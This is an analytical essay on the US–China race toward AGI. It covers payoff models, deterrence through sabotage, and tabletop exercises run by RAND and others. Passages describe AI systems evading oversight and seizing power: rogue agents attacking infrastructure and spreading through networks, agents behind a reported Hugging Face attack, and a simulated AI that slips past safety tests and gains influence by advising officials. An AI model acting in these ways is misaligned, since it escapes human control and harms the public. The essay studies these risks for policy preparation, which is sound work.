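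In the model, two countries each choose between an ordinary pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI, which gives that country a benefit A and the other a benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

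Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is larger than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is smaller, the race is a coordination game, where each country holds back as long as it expects the other to.

For example, if A = 100, B = 20 and x = 30%, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80 = 16. For these values, the table shows what one country can expect to receive if the loss from the danger is 10, and if it is 30.

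| What the two countries do | Danger costs 10 | Danger costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep an ordinary pace | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

A country gains 6 by breaking an agreement to go slowly if the danger is set at 10, but loses 14 if it is set at 30. In both columns, accelerating is still the better response to a rival that is already accelerating, so even a government that was terrified of AI would race if it felt sure that China was racing.

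That conclusion depends on the assumption that one reckless country creates all the danger. If a second racer added more than 16 to the loss, holding back would be better even if the rival raced. Abraham and colleagues accept that changing this assumption could change the countries' choices.

The example also assumes that both governments see the same benefits and dangers. Suppose Washington puts the danger at 30, but Beijing puts it at 10. Beijing would then accelerate no matter what Washington did, and Washington, expecting this, would accelerate too. So a discovery that frightened only the American government would not stop the race.

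In another version of the model, each country sticks to one pace over many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any round. Let p be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. Until it does, a country earns C per round if both go slowly and F if it accelerates alone. Going slowly is stable if C − F exceeds ((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c).

With the values above and the danger set at 10, the last bracket is 16 − 10 = 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the slow path has to be worth only about 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 80%, the slow path has to be worth 24 more. An agreement could therefore last for years and then collapse when the two governments learned that an intelligence explosion had begun, unless the news also convinced both that the danger was much greater than they had thought.

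In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a government races because it believes superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. If that belief is right, a rival about to lose has a reason to attack first. A loss of control would also be catastrophic, and whoever commanded the system could overpower the winner's own democratic institutions. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries face a problem of trust, much like the coordination game, and that cooperation is the better choice.

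The argument against racing works best on people who think the advantage would be overwhelming. But a system could be strong enough to win a war and still follow orders, so someone confident of controlling it might accept the other dangers and race. That person would need evidence about the particular system, which officials would probably not have in the first few days.

### When better information raises the danger

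*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an earlier model in which the danger can increase as the competing teams learn more about each other's abilities.

Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the winner is the team whose ability minus safety is highest. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system will be safe.

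Suppose two teams have abilities that are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and both think losing is as bad as a disaster. If neither knows its own ability or its rival's, each settles on a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% risk of disaster. Cutting safety a little further would improve a team's chance of winning, but the extra risk of disaster would cancel out the benefit.

If both teams can see both abilities, the stronger team can't set its safety level higher than the gap in ability, because the weaker team could then win by cutting its own safety work. A gap of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.1 and leaves a 90% risk of disaster. The average gap between two such teams is one-third, so the average risk is about 67%. This information makes the race safer only if the gap is above 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

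The less a team minds losing, the more careful it can be. If losing were only half as bad as a disaster, a gap of 0.1 would allow a safety level of 0.2. Abraham and colleagues point out that the model doesn't explain why the competitors invest in the race to begin with.

Officials could hardly refuse to find out how large the lead was. But if China was only weeks behind, they would have a reason not to announce it, because both sides might respond by cutting safety work. By contrast, in the RAND model, a country that could check that its rival was keeping a promise to go slowly would be more willing to do the same.

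### If coming second is survivable

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND publication, argues that the United States should prepare to get through the arrival of AGI safely, whatever course it takes. Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race is dangerous and is driven by the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and find ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Their aim is to give leaders on either side less reason to gamble.

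The Cold War offers a model for reducing this fear. Measures such as hiding missiles in submarines meant that neither superpower could expect to disarm the other with a surprise attack. Similarly, a country has less to fear from waiting if it could survive a rival developing advanced AI first.

In the game above, this kind of preparation would raise B, the benefit to the country that comes second. If B were 60 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 16 to 8. That is smaller than a loss of 10 from the danger, so the game would change from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game, and an agreement to go slowly could hold.

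The strategy still depends on how large the first country's advantage is. Preparation would help little if superintelligence could disable every defence within hours, but the country in second place might have time to adapt if the need for factories, materials and physical trials slowed the winner down. Most of the work would have to be finished before the discovery, because in the first week officials could do little more than repair known software flaws and disconnect the most important equipment from the internet.

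### One decision with numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a catastrophe is a loss of 100 and a rival arriving first is a loss of 30, plus the expected loss from the rival's own 20% risk of catastrophe. If the American lab continues, it has a 20% risk of catastrophe. If it pauses large training runs and the use of AI for AI research, the risk falls to 10%, but the rival has a chance q of overtaking it.

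Continuing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20. If the lab pauses and stays ahead, the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the rival overtakes it, the cost is 30 + (0.2 × 100) = 50. The expected cost of pausing is therefore:

10 × (1 − q) + 50 × q = 10 + 40q

This is less than 20 when q is below 25%. Officials would only need to judge whether q was above or below 25%, not estimate it exactly. The table shows how this threshold shifts when one of the other numbers changes.

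| Change to the example | Pausing costs less if q is below |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The rival is careful, with a 5% risk of catastrophe | 40% |
| The rival is reckless, with a 50% risk | 14% |
| A rival arriving first costs 10 | 50% |
| A rival arriving first costs 80 | 11% |
| The pause cuts the American risk only to 18% | 6% |

The administration's view that coming second is especially risky implies that losing would be very harmful. Someone who accepts this view can still favour a pause, but only if the rival is very unlikely to overtake. Frelinger and Mueller's preparations would make losing less harmful, so a pause could be justified at a higher chance of being overtaken.

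The last row shows that if the lab spends a pause waiting and hardly improves its safety, even a 10% chance of being overtaken is too high to justify the pause.

The length of the lead determines q. Suppose officials think the lead is equally likely to be any length from 30 to 210 days, and that the rival overtakes if the pause lasts longer than the lead. A 60-day pause gives q = 30/180, or about 17%. Its expected loss is about 17, so pausing is better than continuing. A 75-day pause raises q to the 25% limit.

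If officials think the lead is between 15 and 105 days, the rival has a 50% chance of overtaking during a 60-day pause (q = 50%), and the expected loss is 30. They should then pause for no more than about 37 days, provided that testers could still halve the risk in that time. Testers might not be able to, since METR's review of Anthropic took twice as long. If public estimates of a four-to-nine-month lead also held for secret work, the rival would not overtake during a 60-day pause.

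### Theft, a matching race and sabotage

The calculation so far holds only if the rival cannot overtake while the lab keeps working. A rival that had stolen the weights might overtake even then. Suppose the chance is 40% if work continues and 50% if it pauses. The expected loss is then (0.6 × 20) + (0.4 × 50) = 32 from continuing and (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 50) = 30 from pausing. Pausing is slightly better even though q is far above 25%, because it adds only ten percentage points to the 40% chance that the rival overtakes anyway.

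China might also match whatever the United States did. If an American sprint led Chinese labs to cut their safety work, and their risk of catastrophe rose from 20% to 40%, the loss from being overtaken would rise from 50 to 70. If an American pause instead had an even chance of leading China to stop too, a q of 40% would fall to 20%, which is low enough to favour pausing. But China would first have to believe that the pause was real, and neither government has said that the new incident channel will include a way to check.

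A rival that expected to lose might attack the lab instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a country would have a reason not to try to dominate others through AI, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then move on to attacking power supplies or bombing data centres.

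This kind of deterrence would not require trust, and a country that was behind could still take part. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A well-defended data centre would be much harder to attack than an unpatched browser, but a lab six months behind the frontier has useful tools for sabotage.

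*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, raises several objections to the doctrine and describes it as profoundly destabilising. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would have reliable enough intelligence about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. One country might also reach superintelligence before the other attacked, and then use it to block the attack.

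The number of targets matters less if China wants only to delay one lab. Corrupting a training run or cutting the power to a few buildings might gain China several weeks. A bigger problem is the lack of a threshold for attacking, because China could miss a real intelligence explosion or attack a lab that was making ordinary progress. The threat of attack would also encourage the leading lab to hide its work and finish quickly, which deterrence is supposed to prevent.

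*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that sabotage is hard to avoid. In a simple game that the United States and China play once, cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated choices or pre-emptive strikes strengthens the incentive to compete. Cooperation becomes possible when the model also includes dangers that build up over time, such as misaligned systems or the spread of the technology. Root disagrees with Abraham and colleagues about whether repeated choices help, but in both models cooperation is easier when the shared danger is greater.

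The possibility of sabotage can also strengthen the case for a pause. Suppose that continuing the research carries a 15% chance of a Chinese attack that would cause a loss of 40. The expected loss from continuing then rises from 20 to 26, and pausing becomes the better choice whenever q is below 40%. This assumes that a pause removes the danger of an attack, which it can do only if China learns of the pause and believes it is real before deciding to strike.

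## What people chose when they rehearsed the crisis

Formal models of the race assume that governments know what they want, but real cabinets disagree and run out of time. Researchers have therefore also used tabletop exercises, in which participants play officials or companies and talk through their decisions as an invented emergency unfolds.

### A two-hour meeting of the president's advisers

RAND held 52 sessions of its Day After AGI series over about a year, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 hours of individual play, according to RAND's Rich Girven. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players each time.

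RAND's researchers expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for officials to deal with them all in advance. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how players rehearse such a crisis. Ten to 16 of them act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet secretaries and other senior officials who advise the president in an emergency. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players, who discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared and recommend one to the president. The situation then changes, usually for the worse, and the players have to decide what to recommend next.

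The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. Players don't have to prepare, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups. Afterwards, analysts go through the notes to find which judgments the players' decisions depended on, and which tools and plans the players wished they had.

### A Chinese crash programme and a company that claims AGI

The Two Moonshots scenario comes closest to the discovery of an intelligence explosion. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. The players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to build AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and asks the government for direct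 support.

The players had to judge whether China could build AGI in a year and whether the American company had already built it, but they couldn't check either claim. They wanted the government to understand advanced AI work at home and abroad well enough to answer such questions. They also wanted a framework for working with the companies as the technology became more powerful.

Players disagreed mainly about what would happen if China reached an intelligence explosion first. Those who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage were more willing to help American labs, even if this made a crisis with China more dangerous. Players also differed over whether AI itself was a greater threat than falling behind.

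| What players believed | What they tended to recommend |
|---|---|
| The first country to build AGI gains a major advantage | An aggressive response that bypasses the government's normal procedures |
| Falling behind China is worse than the danger from AI itself | Hold back Chinese progress or speed up American progress |
| The danger from AI itself is worse | Seek an understanding with China, even at the cost of some of America's advantage |

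The players' definition of AGI also mattered, because it affected how much time they thought they had. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions emphasise how quickly AGI could become superhuman. A player with such a definition in mind would probably feel much more rushed.

These results fit the calculations about fear of a rival, in which a larger loss from coming second made a pause harder to justify. But they don't prove that beliefs about first-mover advantage caused the choices. Someone who already wanted to confront China might come to believe in a lasting advantage because it supported that policy. RAND could test this by giving some groups an intelligence estimate that the advantage would last for decades, and others one that it would disappear within months. If both sets of groups made the same recommendations, the belief would matter less than it seems to.

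The order of events may also have influenced the players. They had already spent a turn worrying about a Chinese programme when the American company asked for help, so the company could look like the solution to their problem. If they had first heard that the company's system was hiding things from its operators, they might have been more interested in a pause.

Many of the players' ideas for speeding up, such as capital investment, looser energy regulations and access to classified data, would probably do little for AI research within weeks.

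Two Moonshots leaves out one of the hardest parts of a real discovery, because the company comes forward itself. Players don't have to find a secret project or deal with executives who want to keep it secret. A company that asks for help also gives the government leverage, since officials could offer computers or protection in return for access for inspectors and a say in what the system does next.

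### An attack that nobody can explain

In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the American government can't tell who is responsible.

Fifty players in four groups went through this scenario in 2025. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The groups were very different. Nine of the 12 people in one group were junior analysts, while all 11 in another had worked in government, three of them at the most senior level.

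In every run, the players' response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, with China in it if possible |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

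The players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking Chinese engineers to help it search for an AI agent. If the players guessed wrong, they might start a war with the country whose help they needed most.

They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including protecting military communications and critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government that discovered an intelligence explosion could likewise start with steps that would be useful whether the systems were safe, misaligned or controlled by someone seeking power.

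A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack without human control. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

One week may be an optimistic estimate for identifying the attacker. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, even though it had the records.

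All four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents, but they didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment. They also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted the government could do it. Officials would need to know where the machines were and get help from the companies that made or operated them, some of which were foreign. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks it would need to organise the response.

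Two groups argued about what to ask of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy machines that could be dangerous, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery.

Once they knew the agents were out of control, all four groups considered international cooperation vital, including with China. Smith and colleagues report that the groups wanted a back channel to Beijing ready before a crisis. The two governments have since agreed on an incident channel, which might meet part of that need if it works. Players agreed less about whether to pause AI development in general. Even though AI had caused the disaster, at least some people in every group wanted to keep developing it for cyberdefence during the attack.

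Players in a larger set of exercises, about biological weapons, had a similar argument about where to intervene. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten sessions in which 119 participants faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus, while governments and other groups raced to get similar weapons. The players disagreed over whether to restrict the AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which again meant finding out sooner what was happening.

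### What happened in 43 simulated races

RAND's players are all on the same side, so the Chinese government does only what is written in the scenario. In Intelligence Rising, people also play the rival governments and companies, and can spy on each other, make deals and break them. Participants compete to build radically transformative AI, a system powerful enough to reshape society.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent specialist questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had learned, and they identified twelve recurring patterns.

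Companies usually ended up racing. They told governments that safety was important but often gave it low priority internally. American companies tended to side with the United States and Chinese companies with China. Policy was slow and mostly reactive. Players also tried to collect the researchers, data and computing power they needed to go faster.

Theft of model weights or the secrets behind better algorithms was one of the most common events, and cyberwarfare was widespread. Several teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time. If that happened in reality, a country that had taken large risks to be first might gain little advantage. But the games can't show how likely this is, because the result depends on how fast the rules let each team progress.

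When the race divided the players into two national blocs, the bloc that was behind often used military action to stop the leading bloc from deploying its system. Root also found sabotage hard to avoid in a mathematical model of the race.

Attempts to slow a rival could cause trouble much earlier. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris game with 12 players in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China within about an hour. The moderator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Across the 43 games, chip supply disruptions slowed AI progress but didn't stop it, and made the world less stable.

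Players usually cooperated only when a government forced them to. American teams found public-private partnerships easier to arrange than nationalization, which came more easily to Chinese teams. Even after players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they had trouble trusting each other and often deceived each other. Yet the facilitators say good outcomes almost always depended on rivals working together.

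The experience made the facilitators much more worried that fear of losing the race could lead to war between the United States and China. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that protected the independence of Western countries. They now think a good result often requires each side to be confident that it can keep its own system of government. Giving both sides that confidence is another way to make second place less frightening. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reached this idea by watching players instead of calculating payoffs.

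Some of these patterns may reflect the game's design more than how a real crisis would unfold. Its designers built it around race-like conditions, and it is partly meant to make players more aware of catastrophic risks, so it is not very surprising that teams race and come away worried.

The facilitators also found China more consistent than the United States, where elections interrupted long-term plans. But in one game that players described publicly, two people shared the American role while one experienced player controlled China. Using a single player could make China seem more united than it is, because real Chinese leaders have to manage ministries, companies and factions that may disagree with them.

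### When only one country wants to pause

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario includes the Oversight Committee, runs exercises in which someone also plays the AI systems. That player draws the systems' goals from a set that includes safe, dangerous and mixed ones. The other players don't know at the start whether they can trust the AI. A session can last more than six hours.

One participant compared two of these games. In the first, the American government was more capable and more worried about AI than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the capable and cautious country, and it considered both human extinction and American domination unacceptable. The other governments and the labs behaved roughly as the players expected real ones to, and the AI systems won easily.

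The participant thought the difference came from bargaining power. Without a deal, the United States could expect to win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China could expect to lose, so it was willing to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. When China was the cautious country, it had nothing to offer an American government that didn't want to stop. It couldn't even persuade Brazil, an economic partner, to support its proposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States.

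If this is right, the American government's attitude matters more than China's, and a president who wants a joint pause should not assume that Beijing would refuse. But the first game gave the United States a government that wanted to pause, so it can't show how likely such a government is. And the second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have played more boldly and pushed for a deal earlier.

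The second game also included a struggle for power inside an American lab. The outcome depended on who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts work. Officials planning a security takeover would need to control both, because guards could hold the building while someone inside kept giving the AI instructions.

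The lab's safety tests had not revealed the problem. The AI wanted power but kept to certain ethical limits, so it avoided the blatant misbehaviour that the tests looked for. It gained influence by advising people. Every important player eventually needed an AI adviser to keep up, and the systems used conflicts between humans to advance their own aims. The participant wasn't sure that real systems would be so persuasive. Still, officials in a crisis might well ask the lab's best model for advice, and they should avoid doing so if they are trying to establish whether it is loyal.

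At one point, conventional missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres. This made Taiwan more important, because its new chips became a larger share of the remaining computing power. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds three a month, one month's production equals 3% of the total. If an attack destroys 70 units, it equals 10% of the remaining 30. An attack intended to end the race could therefore give both countries a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan.

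### Officials outside Washington

Most governments would face a different problem, since the leading labs are in other countries. In Europe, RAND tested what might happen if a government had a lab of its own to protect. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

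The players' country has publicly supported and funded the developer of an advanced model called FlowGPT, which criminals are now using to carry out many cyberattacks. If ministers act against the company, they damage a strategic asset and admit a mistake. They also cannot reliably assess the model, so they depend on what the developer chooses to tell them. The players spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one.

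Then a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards. The government loses most of its leverage, because restricting FlowGPT no longer keeps the technology away from criminals. A government that learned of an intelligence explosion would lose leverage the same way if somebody published the weights before it acted.

The FlowGPT scenario shows the risk that a government with a stake in a lab will hesitate to restrain it. But Shamir and colleagues also report that public funding and government purchases could help officials get more information. A government would therefore do best to demand access to a lab's internal models before it pays.

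Canada's exercise was less like a crisis meeting. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises a full-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, organised it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five possible situations in 2030, ranging from a halt in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody could control. Two others involved controllable superintelligence, held by a single actor in one case and by competing actors in the other.

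The recommendations went further towards a pause than those from RAND's American sessions. One was to prevent anyone from building AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate decision-making process had found the risk tolerable. Another was to have checks at the company, national and global levels, so that no executive, political leader or country could use AI to take power. A third was for governments to consider agreed limits on sabotage and retaliation in case cooperation failed, to make escalation less likely.

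Canada would lose less from such a ban than the United States or China, which have most of the labs that would have to stop. The participants also received a background paper on the scenarios beforehand, and the final text doesn't necessarily represent all of their views. The text is better evidence of what a group of experts thought governments should prepare than of what a Canadian cabinet would do under pressure.

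### Which courses the players chose

| Course | Where players favoured it | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Joint oversight | Two Moonshots players wanted a framework for working with companies, and American teams in Intelligence Rising formed partnerships with them | Officials couldn't check what the companies told them |
| Taking control | Intelligence Rising, where it came more easily to Chinese teams | American teams found partnerships easier to arrange |
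| Pause | The AI Futures game with a cautious American government, and the Canadian recommendations | Rivals cheated, or the leading country refused |
| Speeding up | Many Two Moonshots players, and most companies in Intelligence Rising | Investment took time, and losing teams sometimes attacked |
| Contacting the rival | All four Robot Insurgency groups, once they knew that AI agents were to blame | They had no back channel ready |

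Contacting the rival is the only option with a clear count of how many groups favoured it. But the players had learned for certain that the agents were out of control and already attacking many countries, so their choice is weak evidence of whether officials would tell Beijing about a secret American system that still seemed to be obeying orders.

For the other courses, the published findings mostly describe what "participants" or "teams" did. Predd and colleagues' summary of Two Moonshots explains why some players wanted to speed up and others preferred an understanding with China, but doesn't say how many were on each side. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising use words such as "often" and "generally". Nobody can calculate from these accounts how likely a real government would be to choose a pause.

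Players in several exercises lacked a plan written in advance, a quick way to coordinate with other countries, and independent experts who could assess a model. That overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the American and European sessions used versions of the same RAND method. RAND's notetakers also listen specifically for missing capabilities and plans, so they were bound to find some. The real events of 2026 are better evidence that officials lack independent information, because governments depended on OpenAI's own account of what its agents had done.

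### How much a few games can prove

Even if every group in a few games makes the same choice, the true share of groups that would make it could be well below 100%. The table shows the lowest share that would still produce a unanimous result at least 5% of the time.

| Number of runs, all with the same result | True share could be as low as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 43 | 93% |

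So even if all four Robot Insurgency groups wanted China's help, about half of similar groups might not. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and identical, which they aren't. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between sessions. The people who ran Intelligence Rising used much the same rules for years, so a mistake in them could produce the same misleading result 43 times.

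Individual players aren't independent either, because they hear one another speak. One confident former official could persuade a whole table. RAND could ask each player to write down a recommendation before anyone speaks and another at the end, as the organisers of the workshop on government-led AI projects did. That would give RAND about 13 separate answers per session and show how many people changed their minds.

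Designers also decide what players can know and do. They chose the $200 billion, the 12-month deadline and the options on the staff's list. For Robot Insurgency, RAND's team emphasised a loss of control because the possible harm was so large. Some of the funding came from donors who take that danger seriously, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, though RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. In games with a moderator, much depends on the moderator's quick judgments. One player of an AI Futures game wished he could trust that its responses to creative strategies were realistic and not limited by the moderator's time.

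No player loses a real election after ordering a pause, and nobody dies if a sprint goes wrong. This could make players bolder than real officials, or more willing to cooperate with China than a president who has to defend the decision on television. Americans in Intelligence Rising also had trouble switching between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one, so a game may not show how much the choice depends on who is in office.

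A real government might not hold the meeting that RAND simulates. The Trump administration skipped a formal review by other agencies when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. In a similar hurry, a few people close to the president might decide before the rest of the Principals Committee heard the news.

CNAS ran an exercise on a war over Taiwan in which the players had time for only two moves, covering the first six days. It warned that tabletop exercises are "indicative" rather than predictive, and said researchers should test the results with more exercises and other kinds of analysis. Exercises on an intelligence explosion are most useful when they reveal a practical problem that officials can then check. For example, if players can't work out whom to call at a cloud company, real officials can find out the same day whether they have the number.

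RAND plans to change its scenarios in ways that could produce stronger evidence. Future Robot Insurgency players might be able to identify the attacker quickly, or start with better-protected infrastructure. If they do no better than earlier groups, the missing capability was probably not the main problem. The same approach would work for an intelligence explosion. Some groups could start with inspectors inside the lab and a tested communication line to Beijing, and others with neither.
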